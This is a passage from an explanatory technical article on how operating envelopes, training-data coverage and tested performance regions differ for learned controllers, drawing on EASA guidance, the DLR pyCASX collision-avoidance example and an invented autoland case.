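# Telling Operators Where a Learned Controller Can Be Relied On: Operating Envelopes and Training Coverage

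## What an operating envelope is and why operators need to know it

An operating envelope is the declared set of conditions in which a system's makers intend it to work. For an aircraft function, it might set limits on wind, visibility, speed and type of runway. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, notes in its 2024 concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* that aviation already records such conditions, but less formally than machine learning systems require. Those systems include learned controllers, which are control or advisory functions whose input-output behaviour developers fitted to data, or found by trial and error in simulation, instead of writing it as rules. The operator is the person who uses or supervises the system while it runs, such as a pilot, an air traffic controller, a remote operator or a driver.

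Suppose developers trained an automatic-landing controller on simulated landings, few of which had crosswinds above 12 knots. (The example is invented, and the numbers here and below are illustrative.) The manual allows crosswinds of up to 20 knots. On today's approach the crosswind is 18 knots and there is haze. The sensors all work, the display shows the same autoland label as it would in still air, and the crew receives no message. The crew has every reason to expect a normal landing and may well get one, but the chance of one has dropped, and no cockpit instrument shows that.

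### Why the limit carries no label

An engineer who writes a conventional control function can also write a rule that disconnects it above a stated wind speed and shows the disconnection on the display. A learned function has no such rule unless somebody adds a separate monitor around it. Neural networks "do not embed clear failure modes" that an unfamiliar input would trigger, according to *Interpretable Out-Of-Distribution Detection Using Pattern Identification* (2023), a paper on image classifiers. The network computes an output for an unfamiliar input as it would for any other. Fault detection does not help either, because every component is working as designed. Road-vehicle engineers have a separate standard, ISO 21448, for performance that falls short without any fault.

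Sometimes a learned controller's performance declines gradually as conditions worsen. In *Curriculum-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Autonomous Rocket Landing under Atmospheric Uncertainty* (2026), a controller made 100,000 simulated descents and landed safely in 96.7% of them. On a weather-severity scale from 0 to 1, its success rate stayed near 99% up to 0.6, then fell to 96.3% in the next band and 88.1% in the worst. About 60% of failures came from that worst band. Someone who had watched only mild-weather landings would have seen almost no failures, and could not have learned from the overall success rate where the failures occurred.

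Other controllers fail in scattered parts of their operating range. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) tested a controller for the J-turn, in which a car reverses, spins through 180 degrees and drives off forwards. The controller's developers had reported 90.11% success on dry asphalt from a single starting condition. In 1,152 simulated trials under varied conditions, the car completed the turn 18.7% of the time, and in 16.9% of trials it had also stopped spinning and sliding by the end. Part of the drop comes from detuning the controller. Besides the weather and the car's initial state, the trials varied two of the controller's own thresholds, the reverse speed and the heading at which it switches phases.

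The pattern of failures is more useful here than their number. Switching phase later helped at a reverse speed of 10 metres per second but prevented the turn at 6. Half of the twelve threshold combinations never produced an acceptable result, yet there were small groups of successes at 14 and 18 metres per second. Rain, with the slipperiest road, gave 22.6% acceptance, slightly better than the 20.1% in clear or cloudy weather, so a driver who reasonably assumed that slippery roads are worse would have misjudged where failures were likely. Fog gave only 4.9%, but the car was already rolling at the start of those trials, so the fog itself may not be the cause. Every trial that began half a second after the simulator placed the car in the scene failed, in all weathers, probably because the car was still settling on its suspension.

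Vision-based aircraft taxiing has the same unevenness. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) computed the starting positions from which a camera-guided aircraft would end up in an unsafe state, both in the morning and at 9 p.m. From some positions, the aircraft failed only in the morning, because a runway marking that the camera could not see at night misled the network. From others, it failed only at night. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) added cloud cover and again linked failures to well-lit markings, which few pilots would expect to be a hazard.

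### Three boundaries that people confuse

When someone says that a controller is "outside its limits", they may have any of three boundaries in mind.

The declared envelope is a statement. Its makers write it down, and it is normally the only one of the three that reaches the operator. (EASA has formal terms for it at two levels of detail, the operational domain and the operational design domain.)

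Training coverage is how fully and how densely the training data fill that envelope. *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an aircraft policy for which each training run had gusts and a steady wind, drawn from 3 to 5 metres per second and from any direction. A steady wind of 10 metres per second lies outside that range, and so does a calm day. Density matters too, since a value can lie inside the design domain but seldom occur there, which EASA calls an "edge case".

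The performance region is the set of conditions in which tests have shown that the controller meets its requirements. Jiang and Yang (2026) give the mathematics for landing in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*. A landing is safe if it meets every touchdown limit, including position, vertical speed and pitch. For a fixed condition ζ, such as a particular wind, p(ζ) is the probability of a safe landing. If the required probability is at least p₀, the performance region consists of the conditions for which the tests support p(ζ) ≥ p₀. A single success rate for the controller instead averages p(ζ) over some distribution of conditions, so it can change when the distribution changes even though the controller stays the same.

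The edge of the region is also uncertain, because only a finite number of tests can be run. Ten safe landings out of ten and 200 out of 200 are both 100%, but the second is stronger evidence. In a simplified two-dimensional simulation, one of the controllers that Jiang and Yang tested landed safely 95.7% of the time, against a requirement of 95%. They calculated only a 57% probability that its true success rate met the requirement.

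A sketch with crosswind on the horizontal axis and visibility on the vertical axis shows how the boundaries differ. The declared envelope is a rectangle covering crosswinds up to 20 knots and visibility of at least 2 kilometres. Most of the training landings are below 12 knots, at every visibility from 1.5 kilometres up. A few are between 12 and 20 knots, and none are above 20. The performance region is irregular. In visibility above 6 kilometres it extends to 23 knots, beyond the declared envelope, but at 3 kilometres it reaches only 10 knots. It also has a small hole near 6 knots and 5 kilometres, where haze makes one painted marking look like another. Nobody ran tests in visibility below 2 kilometres.

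| Condition | Declared envelope | Training data | Test results | What an operator might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 knots, 3 km | Inside | Sparse | Below requirement | Both figures are within limits, so the landing will be normal |
| 6 knots, 5 km | Inside | Dense | Below requirement | Training covered this thoroughly, so it must be safe |
| 18 knots, 9 km | Inside | Sparse | Meets requirement | Training hardly covered this, so I have to take over |
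| 22 knots, 9 km | Outside | None | Meets requirement | It landed well last time, so the 20-knot limit means little |
| 8 knots, 1.7 km | Outside | Dense | None | It trained in haze like this, so it can land in it |

The 18-knot approach in haze is the one from the opening example. The case in the 22-knot row may be the most harmful over time, because a pilot who learns from one good landing to discount the wind limit will also discount it on a day with 3 kilometres of visibility. *Learning step-level dynamic soaring in shear flow* (2026) includes maps of this general kind. It plots the success rate of a learned soaring policy against pairs of conditions, such as wind direction and target direction, with a dashed contour where success passes 90%.

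Researchers have found mismatches between training data and performance in real systems. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, distinguish inputs that resemble a network's training data from inputs on which the network is right. A check that rejects unfamiliar inputs misses the network's errors on familiar ones, which is dangerous, and discards its correct answers on unfamiliar ones, which makes the system less available. Someone must also choose where "unfamiliar" begins. When they brightened a set of test images in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%, with no obvious place to draw the line. They studied single images, for which an answer is right or wrong, whereas a landing condition has a probability of success, but the distinction between familiarity and performance still applies.

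A controller can also work outside the conditions it was trained in. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs Using Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) trained an attitude controller for small unmanned aircraft in a simulator without wind. In tests with steady wind and turbulence, the controller still tracked its commanded attitude and did better on the success criterion than the conventional controller in the comparison. An operator who treated the training conditions as the limit would have grounded the aircraft unnecessarily.

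Operators need to know the performance region more than the other two boundaries, but they usually can't find it out. Even expert testers can start without knowing what the training data covered. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing gave a Berkeley team its taxiing network, TaxiNet, without describing the training images, so the team could not know in advance where the gaps in the training data were. The team could look for failures in a simulator, an option that a crew on approach doesn't have. Users tend to get a summary instead. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a passenger who hears that a self-driving car has covered more than a million miles without an accident. The passenger still doesn't know which situations the car cannot handle, and finding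 out during one of them may be too late.

### The operator's task near a boundary

Near a boundary, the operator has to notice that conditions are approaching it, predict what the controller will do there, decide whether to leave the controller in charge, and act while there is still time. The first two tasks correspond roughly to situation awareness, which EASA defines as perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending their meaning and projecting their status into the near future. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions*, use a similar loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, with one loop for the human and another for the machine. The two loops can run at very different speeds. In their invented example, a scheduling assistant recommends a landing order to an air traffic controller. Data at the edge of the assistant's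 envelope may degrade the recommendation, and the air traffic controller has to decide whether to use it before the aircraft arrives.

During the landing, the crew has to notice that an 18-knot wind and haze are both present, and predict that the aircraft may drift and the correction may come late. Then they have to choose between letting the automatic landing continue, landing by hand and going around. At 200 feet, descending at 700 feet a minute, they have about 17 seconds before touchdown to complete any remaining steps.

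A pilot who knows the limits could still fail to notice when the aircraft is nearing them, in part because some limits apply to quantities the pilot has to calculate. Suppose the crew knows that the controller had little training in crosswinds above 12 knots. The tower may report only wind speed and direction, so the crew has to multiply the speed by the sine of the angle between the wind and the runway to get the crosswind. A 25-knot wind at 30 degrees to the runway gives a crosswind of 12.5 knots. If the wind shifts to 45 degrees, the crosswind rises to nearly 18 knots, although the reported speed has not changed.

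Limits that interact are harder still. A wind of 18 knots is acceptable in clear air and visibility of 3 kilometres is acceptable in a light wind, so a person who checks each figure separately won't notice that the two together are unacceptable. The controller's behaviour can also be falsely reassuring. The rocket controller's success rate barely changed over more than half of the weather scale, so experience in that range would have given little warning of how it performed in the rest.

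Operators with a heavy workload have less attention left for noticing when a learned controller reaches the boundary of its envelope. Larwood and colleagues based their example on a December 2023 incident that did not involve a fault in a learned system. An air traffic controller with a complex and heavy workload missed a chance to land an aircraft earlier after it had declared a fuel emergency. Larwood and colleagues suggest notifying the operator at the edge of the design domain, but concede that the edge may be difficult to detect.

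Operators can also be too cautious. Huang and colleagues asked people when they would take over from a program playing the video game Pong. Almost half of those who had seen it act correctly in critical moments still chose to take over in a similar moment. An unnecessary takeover does no harm in a game, but for the crew in clear air at 18 knots it means a manual landing in a strong crosswind or a second approach.

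Regulators recognise the problem in general terms. EASA (2026), in *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, warns that operators may trust such systems too much or too little, and that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggests that authorities ask applicants what the boundaries of the intended domain are and what the system should not be used for. The guidance is only beginning to cover controllers like the one in the example. The 2024 concept paper left out reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method, and EASA (2026) added it only in a proposed third issue, which was open for comment until 12 August.

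Answering those questions well doesn't show that the answers help anyone in the cockpit. Does showing people these boundaries improve their anticipation, meaning that they correctly predict the controller's behavior, or act ahead of it, before it occurs or a warning sounds? How should the system alert the person who may have to take over when the controller is outside its envelope?

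## Writing down the operating envelope

An operating envelope must be written in terms that both engineers and pilots can use before it can be taught or displayed. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, published in March 2024, gives the fullest instructions for European civil aviation. The paper is not binding. It sets out numbered objectives, with suggested ways of meeting them, to give applicants (companies seeking approval for a system) an early view of what they will probably have to demonstrate.

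### From the operation to the model

The applicant first lists everyone who will use the system, with their roles, expected training, and goals in using it. Under Objective CO-04, the applicant then writes a concept of operations, or ConOps, which describes how the system will work in service, including who does which task, how users and the system interact, what risks the applicant already knows about, and a set of operational scenarios. A scenario is a sequence of actions that follows a triggering event in a given setting, such as what the crew does when haze hides the runway markings. EASA wants scenarios for degraded as well as normal operation, so the ConOps for the landing controller should include an approach on which the controller performs badly.

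The operational domain (OD) is part of the ConOps. It states the limits for the product as a whole, including geography and weather. The range of one parameter may depend on the value of another, so a wind limit can tighten as visibility falls. Under objective CO-05, applicants involve representatives of the end users in planning, design and validation. A pilot in that group can point out that a proposed limit refers to something the crew never sees.

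The applicant next splits the system into functions and marks the ones that are learned. In an automatic landing system, the flare (raising the nose just before touchdown) might be learned while the software that reads the radio altimeter is conventional. Only the learned part, which EASA calls the AI/ML constituent, has an operational design domain (ODD). Under Objective DA-03, the applicant defines the ODD's parameters and traces each one to its counterpart in the OD, if it has one.

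Some OD parameters have no counterpart among the network's inputs. An OD can say "visibility of at least 2 kilometres", but a camera-based network receives pixels, whose contrast depends on the haze, the lens, the exposure and the position of the sun. EASA's examples of parameters to add are brightness, contrast and blur from vibration for a camera, and sensitivity and directionality for a microphone.

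The ODD's ranges can also be narrower than the OD's, when the model meets its requirements in only part of the OD. A conventional function or the pilot then has to handle the rest, or the applicant has to shrink the OD. In exceptional cases, one or a few ranges can be wider in the ODD than in the OD, because training on a broader range can improve the model within the narrower one. EASA expects developers to repeat this process several times and suggests that they could stop once the model reaches its required performance. An ODD written this way depends partly on test results, so developers can't finish it before training starts.

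While they iterate, developers also have to look for four kinds of data. A corner case has rare values on at least two parameters at once, such as a strong crosswind with a very low sun. An infeasible corner case is a combination that cannot occur, even though each value is within its own range. An outlier falls outside a declared range. An inlier is an erroneous value that looks normal, such as a wind reading of 8 knots in a 16-knot wind, so a simple range check will not catch it.

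Objective DA-07 requires the applicant to validate the result. EASA suggests a review by experts in how the whole system fits together and by people who develop the learned part. They check whether the parameters are correct and complete, whether the ranges and interdependencies are right, and whether the OD, the ODD and the functional requirements agree. They also check terms defined by meaning rather than by number, such as weather conditions or the period of the year. The review can miss a parameter that none of the experts thinks of.

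Objectives DA-08 and DA-09, which cover requirements that emerge during development and have no parent at system level, are important for operators. Suppose the developers discover that the landing network needs the sun to be at least 10 degrees above the horizon, and the OD doesn't mention the sun. These objectives require the developers to pass the new limit up to the people responsible for the whole system and for its safety assessment. If they don't, the limit stays in an engineering file and the crew flies without knowing about it.

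### Where the rules stand

Issue 02 leaves out reinforcement learning, so it fits the landing controller imperfectly, although the chapter containing CO-04 does not distinguish between kinds of learning. A developer whose controller learned by trial and error can follow the OD instructions reasonably well, but the ODD instructions are written for a fixed set of training examples.

EASA published Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from an explicit store of knowledge), and Level 3 automation. The levels measure how much authority the system has. At Level 2, the system can choose and carry out actions while the user watches and can override it. An example in Issue 02 is a pilot who goes around although the system has decided to continue an autoland. At Level 3, EASA explains, the user may be remote or absent.

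The proposal keeps the pairing of OD and ODD. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's summary of the proposal's opening chapters, EASA calls the pair a "proxy" for traceability. Nobody can trace a network's output to a written rule, so the applicant instead shows that the output arose inside boundaries declared in advance. The summary does not cover the detailed objectives. This section numbers and describes CO-04, DA-03 and DA-07 as Issue 02 does, and a developer should compare them with the final Issue 03 before relying on them.

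Reinforcement learning and Level 3 both make the envelope harder to write. With reinforcement learning, developers can set the range of winds in the simulator, but the controller's own actions determine which speeds and attitudes occur during training. A list of wind ranges therefore describes only part of the training conditions. At Level 3 there may be no crew to compare the tower's wind report with a printed limit, so the system, or someone monitoring it remotely, must be able to check every limit in the OD.

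Binding rules are being developed separately. EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. EASA's terms of reference base the work on Issue 02 and divide it into a general framework, generic guidance on how to comply, and changes to the rules for particular domains. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the head of a flight school's training department lists the operational domain as one of the notice's main subjects.

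The comment period on the notice closed in March 2026. On 10 September, Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported that EASA had not yet published its responses and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to individual aviation domains. EASA had planned that proposal for 2026, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

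EASA expects the definition of ODD parameters to come from industry standards. Two such standards, ED-324 from the European standards body EUROCAE and ARP6983 from SAE International, will set out a process for certifying AI in safety-related aviation products. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, wrote in February that both should first appear that year. In the meantime, developers have had to devise their own formats.

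### A worked specification: pyCASX

Werner and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) devised one such format and applied it to pyCASX, a research system that warns pilots of an imminent mid-air collision and tells them how to avoid it. pyCASX was inspired by ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu, established systems that look up their advice in precalculated tables too big for most certified avionics. It uses neural networks to compress the tables. One network, VCAS, gives vertical advice, such as to climb or descend, and another, HCAS, gives horizontal advice, such as to turn.

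The format is a table with one row per condition. Each row has a top-level heading (scenery, environment or dynamic elements), a sub-heading, the attribute, its value and unit, and a qualifier, "include" or "exclude". Including a range means that the system works throughout it, in every combination with the other included ranges. Excluding a value means that nobody may operate the system there, or that it must switch off. Any attribute missing from the table is assumed to have no effect on the system, and the developers have to validate that assumption afterwards.

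Werner and colleagues used a layered model of the airspace to find the OD's attributes, took initial values from the ConOps and refined them using existing collision-avoidance standards. The resulting table has 37 rows, including altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet, airspeeds up to 600 knots and vertical rates up to 5,000 feet a minute in either direction. All aircraft must use ADS-B, a radio system that broadcasts their satellite-based position and speed. The table excludes terrain, structures and any "adverse conditions" in the weather.

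They then checked whether each OD attribute matters to each network. They sorted the attributes into physical ranges and influences on how aircraft behave, and admit that this sorting depends on the developers' judgement. They kept flight rules because these affect how pilots fly, and therefore the training data, but excluded terrain because a separate warning system handles it.

The remaining attributes had to be converted into network inputs. VCAS uses the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, so altitudes of 31,000 and 32,000 feet become a difference of 1,000 feet. The greatest difference that matters follows from the OD's other values. Two aircraft approaching each other vertically at 5,000 feet a minute each will close 10,000 feet in the 60 seconds that the ODD allows before loss of separation, so the ODD's range is −10,000 to 10,000 feet. Horizontally, two aircraft flying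 head-on at 600 knots each will close 20 nautical miles in a minute, or about 121,500 feet, which is just under HCAS's maximum distance of 122,000 feet. The OD's minimum radio range is also 20 nautical miles.

| Condition | OD of pyCASX | ODD of VCAS (vertical) | ODD of HCAS (horizontal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 10,000 to 66,000 ft | Replaced by height difference, −10,000 to 10,000 ft | No entry |
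| Airspeed | 0 to 600 kt | No entry | 0 to 600 kt |
| Distance between aircraft | Radio range of at least 20 NM | No entry | 0 to 122,000 ft |
| Weather | All adverse conditions excluded | No entry | No entry |
| Position data | GPS | GPS with no error | GPS with no error |
| Person in control | Pilot or remote pilot | Reaction time of 0 s | Reaction time of 0 s |

The last row sets the pilot's reaction time to zero, which should worry anyone who has to explain this system to pilots. Werner and colleagues chose this value in line with earlier research, although reaction time had emerged as a relevant attribute from a model of a two-aircraft encounter. They also note that the system can give its advice early enough only if it accounts for the delay. No human pilot reacts in zero seconds, so the ODD, read strictly, excludes every pilot who might use the system. At the highest closing rate,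 a pilot who takes five seconds to respond loses more than 800 feet of vertical separation before the aircraft begins to maneuver. Leaving the delay out is reasonable in a first demonstration of a method. Giving the assumption its own row at least makes it visible, and a reviewer under DA-07 could reject it.

The table also has columns for the sensor that supplies each ODD attribute's value and the statistical distribution the developers expect. The distribution matters because claims about how well a model will do on new data hold only if the new data come from the same distribution as the old. In the VCAS table, the distribution column is filled in only for the seven attributes that never vary. The other nine entries can't be filled in until someone collects the data. The sensor column is blank for ten of the 16 attributes, but the system can calculate some of these, such as the height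 difference, from other attributes.

Werner and colleagues checked their result against eleven requirements drawn from EASA's objectives and judged that it met eight completely and three partially. Defining the ODD's parameters, the core of DA-03, was one of the three. They also compared their ODD for HCAS with one that MLEAP, an EASA research project on approving machine learning, had written for the same kind of system. MLEAP's version has six numerical ranges, while the HCAS table has 18 attributes. MLEAP's version does not specify the type of aircraft, so the training data could include helicopters, and a monitor built from that ODD would have no basis for flagging one in flight. This is a good argument for the longer list. They also criticized MLEAP for giving no distributions, but most of their own table lacks them too.

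The format's biggest weakness, which Werner and colleagues acknowledge, is that it cannot express a range that depends on another. If different flight rules permit different speeds, the table can show only the union of all the permitted speeds. The format also counts every combination of included values as covered, so the pyCASX table includes an aeroplane at zero airspeed and 66,000 feet, where it could not stay airborne.

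The row on turning shows a less obvious case. Each equipped aircraft must be able to turn at 3 degrees a second or faster, and the table gives no speed for this. In a level, balanced turn the angle of bank φ follows from

tan φ = vω / g

where v is the speed, ω the turn rate in radians per second and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 250 knots, 3 degrees a second takes about 34 degrees of bank. At 600 knots it takes about 59 degrees, roughly twice what an airliner normally uses, and with 30 degrees of bank the aircraft would turn at only about 1 degree a second. The same aircraft can therefore satisfy the row at one permitted speed and fail it at another. Werner and colleagues suggest a formal modelling language as a remedy, one that software could check for contradictions, but such a language would be harder for pilots to read.

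*Data-Centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-Based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) proposes dimensions along which to record each parameter. It then sorts the data that a model may receive in operation into categories and considers what each category means for the model and the system around it. Its example is an aircraft's flight envelope, which shows the speeds at which the aircraft can fly at each altitude. The example is a good one because the envelope's boundary is a curve. An aeroplane at zero airspeed and 66,000 feet falls outside the curve, in the category of infeasible corner cases, and developers need not gather examples of it.

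The DLR table records where each limit came from, so a reviewer can trace the 122,000-foot figure to its source. The categories are more useful for deciding what the system should do with an input, because an outlier may call for a warning while a rare but valid input calls for more training. Werner and colleagues use data only to look for attributes they have missed. They argue against generating an ODD from an existing data set, because the data may not represent the real operating environment and the ODD would have the same gaps. EASA's text leaves open whether an ODD may be specified from collected data.

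### Road vehicles and the other meaning of "ODD"

The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from road vehicles. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, uses it to mean the operating conditions in which a driving automation system or feature is designed to function. These can include restrictions on weather, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road characteristics. A motorway feature might have an ODD of divided carriageways, dry weather and speeds up to 130 km/h. Each feature has its own ODD, so a car may have one for motorway cruising and another for parking.

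J3016 does not specify how to write the conditions down. BSI PAS 1883 (2020), from the British standards body, provides a taxonomy of attributes for developers to choose from. Its three main branches are scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Scenery covers zones, junctions and the drivable area. Environmental conditions include weather, airborne particles such as fog or dust, illumination and connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other traffic and the vehicle itself. ISO 34503 (2023) has the same three branches and also standardises a way of writing an ODD with them. Werner and colleagues took their table format from ISO 34503, so their aviation document includes a row for "scenery" at 66,000 feet.

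A shared taxonomy lets two manufacturers that both exclude "heavy rain" refer to the same branch and give a rate in millimetres per hour. It also lets a regulator see at once that one of them has not addressed fog. Aviation has no equivalent, and Werner and colleagues doubt that one taxonomy could ever serve air traffic control, collision avoidance and landing.

Road engineers also describe conditions through scenarios. An ODD defines where a feature may operate, and a scenario describes what happens there over a few seconds. For example, a van cuts in 15 metres ahead on a wet two-lane motorway and brakes. To avoid missing elements, engineers often build scenarios in six layers: the road, roadside structures, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, the environment and digital information. They then vary the numbers, such as the 15-metre gap, to produce families of tests. Unlike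 a table of ranges, a scenario can capture change over time. Wind that rises from 10 to 19 knots in the last 200 feet of an approach stays within a 20-knot limit, but it makes landing much harder than a steady 19 knots would.

As Werner and colleagues point out, the two traditions use "ODD" for different things. A road ODD describes the complete feature, while EASA's ODD covers only the learned part. The road ODD is closest to EASA's OD, as their shared wording shows. Both J3016 and EASA's note on the OD refer to conditions in which a system is "specifically designed to function".

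| | Road ODD | EASA's OD | EASA's ODD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes | A driving feature | The whole AI-based system | The learned part |
| Typical entry | Divided motorway, no snow | Crosswind up to 20 kt | Image contrast, blur, distribution of crosswinds |
| Main use | Stating where the feature may run and choosing tests | Describing the operation | Choosing training data and monitoring inputs |
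| Can the operator check it? | Mostly | Mostly | Only in part |

Using the automotive meaning of "ODD" in aviation can cause mistakes. A carmaker's engineer who joins an aviation project and is asked for "the ODD" may list weather and runway conditions but leave out camera blur and distributions, so the data team has no specification to work from. More dangerously, an airline manager who knows the term from cars may read a supplier's ODD as a statement of where crews may use the system. If the supplier made the ODD wider than the OD to improve training, the airline will have unintentionally permitted crews to use the system outside the OD.

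For the same reason, "ODD" is a poor term to use with pilots or drivers. They need to know the limits of the complete system, and rules such as UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, concern the vehicle as a whole. "Limits for use" is a better term for them, though engineering documents can keep the acronym.

### An envelope for the landing controller

In the invented landing example, the manual's limits on crosswind and visibility belong to the OD. Suppose the developers now write an ODD for the learned controller, with five parameters divided into bands. (All the figures are illustrative.)

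| Parameter | Limit for the crew (OD) | ODD range | Bands | Source of the value in flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswind | Up to 20 kt | 0–25 kt | 5, each 5 kt wide | Wind report and runway direction |
| Gust spread | None | 0–15 kt | 3, each 5 kt wide | Wind report |
| Visibility | At least 2 km | 1–10 km | 3: 1–2, 2–5 and 5–10 km | Airport weather report |
| Sun elevation | None | All | 4: below the horizon, 0–10°, 10–30° and above 30° | Calculated from time and position |
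| Aircraft mass | Up to maximum landing mass | All permitted masses | 3: light, medium and heavy | Calculated from load and remaining fuel |

Gust spread is the difference between the peak gust and the average wind. The top visibility band includes any airport report of 10 kilometres or more.

The bands divide the ODD into cells, each of which is one combination of conditions, such as a crosswind of 15 to 20 knots with a gust spread of 0 to 5 knots, visibility of 2 to 5 kilometres, a low sun and a heavy aircraft. There are 5 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 540 cells. When the crosswind exceeds 20 knots, the developers exclude gust spreads above 10 knots, because the rudder could not correct for peaks of 30 knots or more. This dependency removes one crosswind band combined with one gust band, in every combination of the other three parameters, which is 1 × 1 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 cells, and leaves 504. The DLR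 table has no place for such a condition, so all 540 cells would have remained in the ODD.

This ODD is wider than the OD in two parameters, crosswind and visibility. A crew that starts an approach in a permitted 19 knots may meet 23 near the ground, and a controller trained only up to 20 knots would then encounter stronger wind for the first time just before landing. The wider ODD requires more training data. Only 4 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 288 of its 504 cells lie within the crew's limits, so the developers have to fill the other 216 with landings that no crew may deliberately attempt. The existing training set contains nothing above 20 knots, so the top crosswind band will stay empty until they simulate landings in those winds.

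The example is also simpler than a real ODD would be. The controller uses a camera, so under DA-03 its ODD should include parameters for the image. Adding three bands of contrast and three of blur would increase the number of cells from 504 to 4,536. This growth pressures developers to leave parameters out, but also gives them a reason to ask whether each one affects the controller's performance.

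### How a written envelope goes wrong

Even a complete envelope can contain limits on quantities that nobody can observe in flight. Werner and colleagues accept that sensors cannot measure every ODD parameter directly, and that some, like the weather in a picture, matter mainly when developers collect data. That is fine for a data specification, but a crew cannot obey a limit on a quantity it does not know. For example, under international reporting rules, a routine airport weather report normally mentions gusts only if they exceed the average wind by 10 knots or more. A crew could therefore use the report to apply the ODD's 10-knot limit on gust spread, but not a 5-knot limit. Reported visibility can also differ from visibility along the camera's sloping line of sight, because the report describes conditions near the ground some minutes earlier. If the controller turns out to be sensitive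 to such a parameter, the writer has to find a measurable substitute and set the limit cautiously enough to allow for the mismatch.

Vague words cause similar problems. The pyCASX table excludes "adverse conditions" of weather without defining them, and an exclusion in that format means the system must not run. One crew might switch it off in light rain while another leaves it on beside a thunderstorm, and both could defend their reading. "Haze" in the landing example is just as vague. EASA accepts that some parameters, especially in computer vision, need to be defined by their meaning, and Werner and colleagues recommend translating such terms into concrete sensor values where possible. Where it isn't possible, the writer can at least test the wording by showing several pilots the same photographs and checking whether they agree on which ones fall inside the envelope.

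Missing dependencies, like the one between crosswind and visibility in the landing example, are harder to spot because every individual entry looks correct. Reviewers are unlikely to find them all by discussion, since five parameters make ten pairs and the 16 attributes of the VCAS table make 120, even before counting groups of three. Some interactions, like the one between speed and turn rate, can be anticipated from physics, but for a learned controller many will appear only in test results. Omitting a parameter altogether has the same effect. The landing ODD doesn't mention worn paint on the runway, and under the convention in the DLR format, leaving it out is equivalent to claiming that worn paint makes no difference.

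Finally, writers may copy limits from the aircraft instead of finding those of the model. Suppose the 20 knots in the manual came from the aircraft's previous autoland, a conventional system that had been shown to work at that speed. Crews know the figure, but it describes a different controller. The pyCASX ranges were also derived from the system level, without testing where the networks do well. This is easier to defend for pyCASX because its networks compress a table that already holds the right advice, and Werner and colleagues describe a design in which small lookup tables correct the networks' errors. A landing controller has no such table, so its limits have to come from its own tests, which in the example support 20 knots only in good visibility.

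## Measuring how well the training data cover the envelope

Once the developers of the landing controller have written its ODD, they can check how well their training data cover it. Under EASA's Objective DM-07, applicants should verify their data throughout data preparation, and two of the properties they should check, completeness and representativeness, concern coverage. Data are complete if they cover all the parts of the ODD that the requirements specify, and representative if the developers sampled them independently and "according to the right distribution". Both properties apply to the training data, the validation data used during training, and the test data held back for checking the finished model.

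A data set can be complete without having the right proportions, and vice versa. If the developers simulate 20 landings in each of the 504 permitted cells, the data are complete, but a gusty 22-knot crosswind appears as often as a calm, clear day. If they instead copy the weather from 10,000 real arrivals, the proportions are right, but rare conditions may be missing. A combination of conditions that occurs once in 50,000 arrivals has about an 82% chance of not appearing.

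Developers therefore have to trade the two properties off against each other. *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of the MLEAP project, which three contractors wrote for EASA, explains that a model learns rare cases properly only if developers give it more of them than occur naturally. It also notes that estimating either property objectively requires knowing the true extent and distribution of the conditions, which developers seldom do. The proportions matter because mathematical guarantees about new data depend on them. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) calls a match between the inputs in service and the distribution identified during development "an essential prerequisite" for such guarantees.

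### Counting examples in cells

To assess completeness, EASA suggests dividing the input space into hypercubes, which are boxes with one dimension for each parameter, and counting the data points in each. The cells of the landing ODD are five-dimensional boxes. The developers count the training landings whose conditions fall in each cell and list the cells that fall below some minimum. EASA does not specify the minimum. The width of the bands depends on how finely each parameter needs to be resolved.

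*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) turns this suggestion into a complete procedure. Developers merge related parameters where possible, work out how the others depend on each other, and remove combinations that are impossible or harmless. They then divide the remaining space into cells and look for cells without data. Coverage is the share of cells that contain at least one data point, and developers add scenarios until it reaches 100%.

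They tried the procedure on 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulated flights with VCAS, the network that gives vertical advice in pyCASX. These rows are not the network's training data, but the counting works the same way. Dividing relative altitude into 100 bands, the aircraft's own vertical speed into 32 and the time to closest approach into 60 gave 192,000 cells. The data fell in 6,455 of them, or 3.36%.

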